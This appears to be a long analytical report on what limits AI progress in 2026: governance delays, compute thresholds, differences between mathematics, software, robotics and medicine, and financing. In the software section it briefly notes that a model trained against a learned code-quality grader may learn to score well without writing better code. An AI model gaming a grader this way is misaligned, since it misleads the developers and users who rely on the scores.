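| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pre-training of its next model | Other research | At least 6 weeks |

The 2026 delays are shorter than the earlier ones, but each week of delay now holds back more progress. If METR is right that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did in 2024 and 2025, a six-week delay now holds back as much progress as a 12-week delay did then. At its recent pace, Anthropic gains about 2 points on Epoch AI's index in six weeks, as much as OpenAI's lead over it in September.

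### How much progress a delay costs

Delaying a training run slows progress less if research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models during the delay, so a run that starts in January will use better methods than one that started in November.

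Because waiting periods apply to each new model, they slow progress more. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants a law that initially sets this period at 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
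| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians with wide ranges. They are also based on the assumption that the developer observes the wait from now on. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous.

A waiting period is a speed limit in the exact sense. Suppose a laboratory needs T days to build each model with the help of the last one, and must then wait W days before using it. If all its progress depended on the newest model, its pace would fall to

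T / (T + W)

of what it was. With a 14-day wait, a laboratory that needs 90 days per model loses at most 13 percent of its pace, but one that needs only 7 days loses up to 67 percent. The rule therefore has most effect when AI is speeding up AI research, which is its purpose. The real loss would be smaller, since researchers can use the previous model while they wait.

### Enforcing a limit through chips

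A government enforcing a limit on training would need to know who was training what. Chips make this possible because, as Sastry and colleagues argue, they are detectable, quantifiable, excludable (a supplier can withhold them) and made through a concentrated supply chain.

Large training runs are easy to detect, but small ones are hard to detect. The table shows what it takes to finish a run in 90 days with H100s at 40 percent of peak speed, including cooling and other equipment.

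| Training compute | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 55 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 5.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.55 megawatts |

The largest of these runs needs a site that satellites and grid operators would notice. The smallest would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to use these properties. An international registry could record who owns each advanced chip, and cloud companies could report customers whose jobs exceed a threshold. Chipmakers could limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer could run finished models but not link the chips into a huge training cluster. Under multiparty control, a risky run could start only if several parties approved it. Some of these ideas are in trials, while others still need basic research. These tools could also expose private data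 and trade secrets, or give whoever controls the chips too much power.

### Why fixed thresholds lose their force

As software improves, the compute needed to produce a given dangerous capability gradually falls below any fixed threshold. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since the EU AI Act became law in August 2024, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the time needed about 8 × 10^23 by December 2026. At tenfold a year, it needed about 4.5 × 10^22.

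By the formula C = 6ND, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold and a tenth of the Californian one, although later training would add to this. Yet CAISI rated it about as capable as GPT-5. The European rule has some flexibility, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

Small specialised models can also beat large general ones at a particular task. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compares two models that outline objects in photographs, a skill with military uses. The model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard accuracy test, compared with 73.4 for the one with 3 billion. The paper concludes that regulators should look at the data behind a model as well as its size.

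None of the compute thresholds that Ansari reviews includes inference compute, which leaves another gap. Ansari points out that a developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training might then take 10^24.

This way of avoiding a threshold is more useful to developers who need fewer answers from their model. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 10^16 FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens of reasoning, ignoring attention. A developer that saved 10^26 FLOP in training could therefore generate 10 billion such answers before using up that saving. A company with a billion users might need that many quite soon, but a group planning a few cyberattacks never would, so the loophole is most useful to the people regulators have most reason to worry about.

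Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern models while they run, such as checking customers' identities. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but none would work well against a capable state running its own models. A compute threshold is still an easy first filter, since it spares small developers and helps regulators decide where to look.

### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, the leaders of the largest laboratories began to argue publicly for slower progress. A researcher had just resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with others. Days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry, including his own company, to slow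 down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI development to be slow enough to be safe but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, waiting periods, and a government power to block dangerous training runs and releases. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change as safety methods improved.

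Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, Lifland would have development resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. Lifland would also rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than block models that reach a dangerous level of ability, because the science of judging that level is still poor.

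Some observers suspect commercial motives. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so pausing a training run would have freed chips it needed. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, notes that a coordinated slowdown would ease the laboratories' finances, but finds no public evidence that this prompted the calls. Leading companies would also benefit from an agreement that preserved their lead. Commercial motives explain Anthropic's delay less well, because the company acted alone and its competitors did not have to follow.

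A laboratory's motive for pausing a training run matters to the pace of progress only because the pause adds no delay if the laboratory lacked the chips for the run anyway.

International agreements have so far set no limits. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to the Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The agreement contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a signatory could keep every promise in it without delaying any training run.

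### Could governance become the tightest constraint?

Anthropic would have begun pre-training its next model in November without its new safety standard, so the standard was the binding constraint on the start of that run. But Lifland's estimate of two to three days suggests that it hardly limited the overall pace of AI progress.

Governance could become a much tighter limit on progress if AI comes to do most AI research. Experiments and coding would take less time, while a 90-day wait or a government review would take as long as before. These fixed delays would make up a growing share of the time between models, as Amdahl's law implies. A serious accident could also lead governments to impose far stricter rules at short notice.

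Competition is the main reason to doubt this. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), writes that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that waits longer than its lead loses first place, and the frontier then moves at its rival's pace. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any lead, and concludes that only an agreement with China would give enough time.

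Such an agreement looks distant. China called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), and Amodei's plan does ask for cooperation with China while keeping the export controls. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties. Many governments would also struggle to enforce an agreement. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed. As a small step, the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

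Amodei argues that competition can also make companies more cautious. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and Amodei reports that those companies then take more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic's success also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Both effects are probably real. OpenAI adopted outside assessors within about a month of Anthropic doing so, which is consistent with Amodei's account, but no rival had announced a matching delay to pre-training by early December.

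Good rules might speed up progress by making people trust AI. Altman thinks slowing down is worthwhile because it maintains public confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Customers who trust a product buy more of it, and towns that trust the industry may be readier to accept its data centres. The revenue and the sites would support larger training runs. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would take years to appear, while a delay slows work immediately. The effect is most plausible for rules that prevent a major accident, because the public reaction to one could hold up the industry for much longer than six weeks.

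## Why mathematics, software, robotics and medicine face different limits

A pause in training holds back every ability of the next model, but most other limits affect some abilities more than others. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics, but the company's best released model could not put a single item of laundry into a simulated washing machine.

Premise 4, that the same four foundations matter for every kind of capability, is true in the weak sense that every model needs data, an architecture, chips and permission. But the tightest limit may differ between fields, because fields vary greatly in how long it takes, and how much it costs, to find out whether an attempt has succeeded.

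### Mathematics

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This makes it an almost perfect grader for reinforcement learning, even on problems so hard that a less reliable grader would mostly reward wrong answers.

Lean cannot tell whether the formal statement matches the question the mathematician had in mind, or whether the theorem was worth proving.

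When Epoch AI launched a benchmark of unsolved problems in early 2026, AI had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but their importance was hard to judge. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that by August an unreleased version of Astra had produced new results on ten problems that matter to specialists, several of which also interest mathematicians more broadly. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $200 per problem. The model then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

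A much larger release, of 722 manuscripts, followed on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they covered 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers for errors in less than 24 hours. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

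About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Human readers have to check the other 400 or so, and OpenAI warned that some of those papers' results may be wrong.

Data is probably not the main limit here, because a developer can generate practice problems and grade the answers automatically. The cost of running the model, at $200 or three hours per result, doesn't seem to limit results at this level either. The model might solve some of the other 91 percent of the problems with longer attempts, since most got only one prompt, while others may need a stronger model. Both take more compute. But nobody has published how many more problems the model would solve with ten times the effort, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the improvement during 2026 came from larger training runs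 and how much from better methods.

Progress in mathematics is measured best where results are easiest to grade. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark of open problems includes only those whose solutions a program can verify. Much of mathematics consists of choosing questions, inventing concepts and explaining why a result is true, and no program grades these. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the 722 papers "the beginning, not the completion". Compute looks like the tightest limit on proving theorems, but understanding is more likely to be limited by judgment and the time of the people who read the proofs.

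### Software

Programmers also have automatic graders, but these check less of what matters. A test can show that a program gives the right output, but not that the code is easy to read, fits the rest of the project or avoids duplicating existing code. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, care about all of these.

The most direct comparison of tests with human review comes from METR, which in 2025 tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on 38 percent of them, but METR's staff reviewed the work and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without changes.

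Models have improved enormously since then, and a newer benchmark applies the stricter standard from the start. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models have shown they can write correct code, but not yet whether they can write good code. Their company, Cognition, released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. Some of the missing points may reflect harder tasks rather than poor style, and the score alone cannot separate the two.

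Open-source projects provide data on code quality through their public records of accepted and rejected changes, which often include reviewers' comments. An AI developer can use these records to train a grader that predicts whether maintainers would accept a change. Such a grader is less reliable than the proof checker Lean, and a model trained against it may learn to score well without writing better code. Some faults, such as a design that makes every later change harder, also take years to appear.

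Long tasks also slow training. If a model works for ten hours before anyone can grade the result, 1,000 consecutive rounds of training take 417 days. Developers can avoid some of this wait by updating the model before every attempt has finished, or by grading intermediate steps. But each grade of a finished task still requires ten hours of computation, so the limits from compute and data become hard to separate as tasks get longer.

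A shortage of reliable ways to grade models' work probably limits progress in software slightly more than a shortage of chips does. Models do best on tasks where tests can determine whether the code is acceptable, and less well where maintainers have to judge it. Since activities that need little of a scarce input thrive, this pattern suggests that grading is the scarce input.

### Why data from physical action is costly

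Robots cannot learn from the web the way language models do, because people do not write down details such as how hard they grip a cup. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview with the designer of a set of household challenges, describes the usual method. A person performs a task hundreds of times by remotely controlling the robot, and a network learns to imitate the recordings. If each demonstration takes two minutes, recording 300 of them takes an operator ten hours, and that covers only one task on one kind of robot.

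Trial and error on real machines is slow too. The robotics company XDOF runs 480 test attempts a day on six two-armed workstations, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. At that rate, a million attempts would take nearly six years. A software company could run a million attempts at a coding task all at once by renting more computers.

Simulation removes this problem for some skills. *Simulation and Human Mocap*, an online primer, describes HOVER, a controller that keeps a humanoid balanced while it follows instructions on where to put its head, hands and feet. Nvidia's researchers trained it in a simulator that ran about a year of practice in 50 minutes, and it worked on a real robot without further training. Walking suits simulation because the physics of rigid limbs is well understood. Cloth, liquids and friction between fingers and objects are harder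 to simulate accurately, so skills that depend on them transfer less well to real robots.

Video can also replace force sensors in some household tasks. The designer of the household challenges had thought that a robot would need these sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone by adding more video demonstrations, though an operator still has to spend time providing them.

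General models now also help make training data. Google's Gemini 4 Argon turns real scenes into simulated ones for practice and analyses why attempts failed, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

### Robots in simulation, laboratories and factories

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

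Astra succeeded every time at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. Every other model also succeeded every time at walking. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack. The models had so little practice that the test mostly measures what they already knew, so it does not show that they could never learn to do laundry in a simulator.

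Results on real robots are improving quickly. On XDOF's 16 two-armed tasks, the average success rate rose from 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. But harder tasks remain slow and expensive. On another real-robot benchmark, the top language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of tokens, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

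*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the model of that name as Google DeepMind's most capable for turning images and instructions into movement. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, another model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved a humanoid robot's arms and hands. The robot picked loose metal brackets from bins and sorted them into containers with 96 percent success.

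That figure is hard to interpret because, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the robot worked. If 96 percent applies to each bracket, a robot that has to place 20 of them would finish without a mistake only 44 percent of the time. A production line would need much greater reliability, or a person nearby to correct errors.

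Gains also varied by task in DeepMind's laboratory tests. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing a toolbox and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

### What limits robotics

Playground combines many robot benchmarks in one index and measures progress by the odds that the best system outscores an older model, π0. These odds doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks after September 2026. Most of the recent jump came from general language models that control robots by writing code, while dedicated robot models stayed close to the slower trend.

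We would expect this result if physical data were scarce. Dedicated robot models, which rely heavily on demonstrations, advanced steadily, while language models, which are trained mostly on other data, overtook them. But the result also shows that the shortage is easier to work around than it seemed a year earlier.

Speed is a second limit for robots. A humanoid's balance controller typically sends new commands to the joints about 50 times a second. For 29 joints, that is 1,450 numbers a second, far more than a large language model can generate. In Anthropic's robot tests, language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. DeepMind's two-model system divides the work in a similar way. Faster inference would help robotics more than mathematics, where researchers can wait an hour for a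 proof.

### Designing a molecule

Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so an early step in making one is to design a molecule that binds to the target protein. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins through reasoning and code. Laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding for all five targets, although specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

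An 11 percent success rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design has the same independent chance of success, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of 20 will bind. Making and testing the proteins takes days or weeks, which is slower than running code but fast enough for many rounds of improvement. A developer could ease this limit by buying more laboratory equipment.

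To become a medicine, a protein that binds its target must also reach the right tissue, stay intact, do no serious harm and change the course of the disease. Only tests in living bodies can establish most of this.

### Testing a drug in people

Clinical trials usually have three phases. The first checks safety in a small group, the second looks for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, its drug for a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

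Insilico announced in February 2021 that it had found the molecule in less than 18 months. If approval comes on schedule, the whole process will have taken 10 to 11 years. By Amdahl's law, instant design would make drug development only about 17 percent faster.

To see where the time goes, suppose that a drug for scarred lungs saves 100 millilitres of lung capacity a year, and that results vary between patients with a standard deviation of 250 millilitres. The usual formula for the number of patients in each of two groups is

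n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

This gives the trial a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect. A one-year trial needs about 260 patients in total. After three months the difference would be only 25 millilitres, so a trial that short would need 16 times as many patients, about 4,200, if the variation stayed the same. Finding that many people with an uncommon disease could easily take longer than the nine months saved, and a short trial would miss harms that appear later.

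#### A data limit, a governance limit or neither?

Governance causes part of the delay in developing a drug. Regulators require trials, and companies wait for permission to begin them, often run the phases one after another, and then wait months for a decision. Without these rules, a company could sell its drug sooner, but it still would not know whether the drug worked until patients had lived with the treatment for long enough.

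Covid-19 vaccines show how much time rules and money can save. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Companies overlapped stages that they normally run in sequence, and governments paid for factories before the results were known. The disease was also spreading so fast that Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people produced a result within months, after 196 participants had fallen ill. A trial for a disease that develops over years would take longer, even with better rules.

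Trial time is therefore mostly a data limit, though governance and patient recruitment add to it. Trial results are also the feedback an AI system would need to learn what makes a good drug, and they are scarce. American regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year, and roughly nine in ten candidates that enter trials fail, which suggests about 500 final results a year. A model can get that many results on coding tasks in minutes. More compute might help predict which candidates will fail, but it cannot shorten the time lungs take to scar.

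### How far training on gradable tasks carries over

The differences between fields would matter less if skills learned on mathematics and code carried over to everything else. The best numbers on this come from robotics, where Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and robot control across 21 language models. Some of this correlation probably reflects a common cause, since a laboratory with more chips and better researchers tends to improve its models at everything.

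In newer models, robot performance has not risen in proportion to coding skill. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 points and the robot rating by 317. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, coding rose by 20 points and the robot rating by only 70. Neither coding skill nor a general intelligence index, which Playground also took into account, can explain this pattern. Playground suggests that laboratories may have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though public results cannot confirm this. If so, progress accelerated when developers supplied the missing data, which is further evidence that data had been the constraint.

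Some abilities do carry over from one field to another. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that Astra built detailed three-dimensional models on a computer in OpenAI's own demonstrations. An OpenAI employee then connected Astra to a cheap robot arm, and after five tries it painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge.

General models seem to bring knowledge and planning to robotics more than skill at handling objects. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated contest in which four general models beat dedicated robot systems at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a dedicated system at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognised a pot but picked it up badly, then lifted it properly once the testers told it to hold the handles.

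The same division appears in office work. Models did worse without a clear measure of success in METR's November tests and, less certainly, in TasteVal. Patel is probably right that general learning methods spread from gradable tasks to others. They spread most easily where the model already has the relevant knowledge and needs to reason better with it, and help much less where that knowledge has to come from new interaction with the world.

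Premise 4 therefore holds only in its weak form. Data of some kind is probably the tightest limit in three of the four fields. But one kind cannot replace another, and a single figure for the world's supply of data is little help in understanding any of these fields.

| Field | Likely tightest limit | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Compute, for problems with checkable proofs | Grading is automatic, and about 91 percent of the problems OpenAI's model attempted produced no posted result | Weak to moderate |
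| Software | Data, in the form of reliable grades for quality and long tasks | The best model in Anthropic's comparison scores 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, and passing tests does not ensure acceptance | Moderate |
| Robotics | Data from physical contact, followed by inference speed | Models that need little robot data overtook dedicated ones but still fail at laundry and dishes | Moderate, and changing quickly |
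| Medicine | Data from clinical trials, with governance adding delay | Laboratories test designs in weeks, while Insilico's drug needs three to four more years | Strong for new drugs |

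## Money, adoption and other constraints missing from the list

Money is the most obvious challenge to premise 5, that no limit outside the list binds sooner than those on it. AI companies have eased many of their shortages by spending more, since money can buy chips, power and expert-written training tasks, but in the autumn of 2026 some companies began to struggle to raise it. Money also cannot shorten the years it takes to learn whether a drug protects a patient's lungs. The list omits human researchers too, but there is no clear sign that their numbers have fallen behind the stock of chips.

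### The cost of fourfold growth

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, own much of the world's AI infrastructure. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, almost 1 percent of world output.

Once the leading laboratories can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require total spending on chips to roughly triple every year. This assumes that a dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power each year (4/1.3 ≈ 3.1).

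Financial analysts expect far less. The spending figures in the table come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

| Year | Hyperscalers' capital spending | Change from the year before | Implied growth in total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | +42% | 2.2-fold |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | +9% | 1.8-fold |
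| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | −8% | 1.5-fold |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | +9% | 1.5-fold |

The last column is a rough calculation. It treats spending since 2024 as the stock of chips, assumes each dollar buys 30 percent more every year, and ignores chips that wear out. Analysts have also been much too cautious recently. Their consensus forecast for AI spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

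### Lenders in the autumn of 2026

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mainly with cash from their existing businesses. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Epoch AI found their capital spending growing about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow only 23 percent. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Goldman Sachs expects them to invest $1.2 trillion in 2027 while their operations bring in $1.1 trillion, according to Wallstreetcn's *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱* (2026), a Chinese news report. Goldman also expects them to borrow more than $400 billion, presumably because they also need cash for other purposes.

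Hoffman (2026) reported in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* that lenders became noticeably more nervous in October. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out, had the most trouble. On 14 October its shares fell more than 15 percent. Bonds it had issued in April traded below 80 percent of face value, at a yield above 15 percent. An analyst pointed out that if CoreWeave borrows at 9 percent and earns 5 percent, it destroys value however large it becomes.

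The caution spread to larger companies. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reports that a large European bank was close to its lending limit for the technology sector, and that the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's credit. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

According to *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026), yields on even top-rated data-centre bonds rose from below 5 percent to nearly 7 percent during 2026. Two extra percentage points on $400 billion of new debt cost $8 billion a year, which the hyperscalers can afford because it is less than 1 percent of what they plan to spend in 2027. The greater risk is that lenders stop buying, and bank analysts warn that selling such bonds becomes much harder as yields approach 8 percent.

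Raising money by selling shares also became more expensive. Over five days in mid-October, American semiconductor shares fell 7.6 percent while the S&P 500, a broad share index, barely moved, according to Wallstreetcn. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent and CoreWeave's 12 percent on 4 December. A company whose shares fall 12 percent has to issue about 14 percent more shares to raise the same amount. Falls like these are weak evidence about AI progress. Forlini attributes the December fall partly to turmoil at Nvidia after its chief executive's Senate hearing.

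The hyperscalers had not cut their plans by early November. Ma reports that they still expected to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027 and that Meta planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares. Analysts at Bank of America thought capital was still ample for companies with good credit ratings.

#### Guarantees from suppliers

Companies with weaker credit can borrow more cheaply if a supplier guarantees the debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, agreed to cover nearly all the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent,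 partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment.

Together with $15.2 billion of loans for data centres, this came to nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concluded that lack of finance was unlikely to limit the leading laboratories' compute in the near term.

That was in August, before lenders became more cautious. Guarantees also concentrate the risk, because if AI revenue disappoints, a chip supplier could lose sales and have to cover its customers' debts at the same time. The amounts are growing, and *AI's future runs through credit desks* (Gul, 2026) discusses a $500 billion financing push by Nvidia.

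### How fast the laboratories' revenue is growing

Optimists reply that customers will pay for the build-out. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had roughly tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. If it tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach $945 billion by August 2028, about what the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year.

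Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it grew more slowly than before. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of computing power obtained on short-term contracts. Since Anthropic could spend that much at short notice, it is probably shorter of chips than of money. Over the longer term, however, it has committed to $895 billion of compute, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

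OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its target, according to Forlini. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and reportedly has $130 billion left, enough for almost three years at that pace.

Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about demand for AI in general. Some early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and customers could choose well-received new models from Google and Amazon instead.

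### Is money separate from compute?

TSMC's most advanced chip production lines were full in 2026, so doubling every laboratory's funding that year would mostly have raised the price of the same chips. The extra money would have had more effect later, by paying for plants that take two to five years to upgrade or build. Because of that delay, a credit squeeze that began in late 2026 would probably reduce the supply of compute mainly from 2028 onwards.

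Money affects progress mainly by relaxing the limit on compute. That alone is a poor reason to leave money off the list, because governance is on the list and also works largely through the other inputs.

Lenders may be reluctant to lend because they expect low returns. El Salvador's banks had plenty to lend, but local businesses had few investments worth making. AI may have a similar problem. Ma cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, and will get at most $3.6 trillion from AI. If lenders believe figures like these, more savings would not make them much more willing to lend.

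Funds are also somewhat scarce in general. The US government borrowed almost $2 trillion in its latest financial year, and Wallstreetcn reports that the yield on its ten-year bonds had recently passed 5.3 percent. Government borrowing on that scale raises borrowing costs for every company, but it cannot explain why CoreWeave's rose so much more than those of top-rated borrowers. Doubts about returns are therefore probably the more important cause.

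### Adoption and the pace of AI's effects

Those returns depend on how quickly people and organisations put AI to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will determine how fast AI transforms society. They agree, for example, that clinical trials hold up new drugs, and they want researchers to ask whether drug testing could become faster. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

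Their argument is about the pace of AI's effects, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. If a hospital takes five years to introduce a system for reading scans, its patients wait longer for the benefits, but the delay doesn't make the best such system any worse. Slow adoption is therefore not direct evidence against premise 5.

Slow adoption could still slow the frontier by limiting revenue. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, almost 60 percent of its revenue. Suppose a laboratory always spends that share and a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year. If its revenue triples in a year, it can buy 3.9 times as much computing power, but only about twice as much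 if slow adoption holds revenue growth to 50 percent.

Investors can make up the difference for a while, but they are less willing to when sales disappoint. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue stopped growing because its customers did not increase their spending, and that the company has struggled to complete its smaller funding round.

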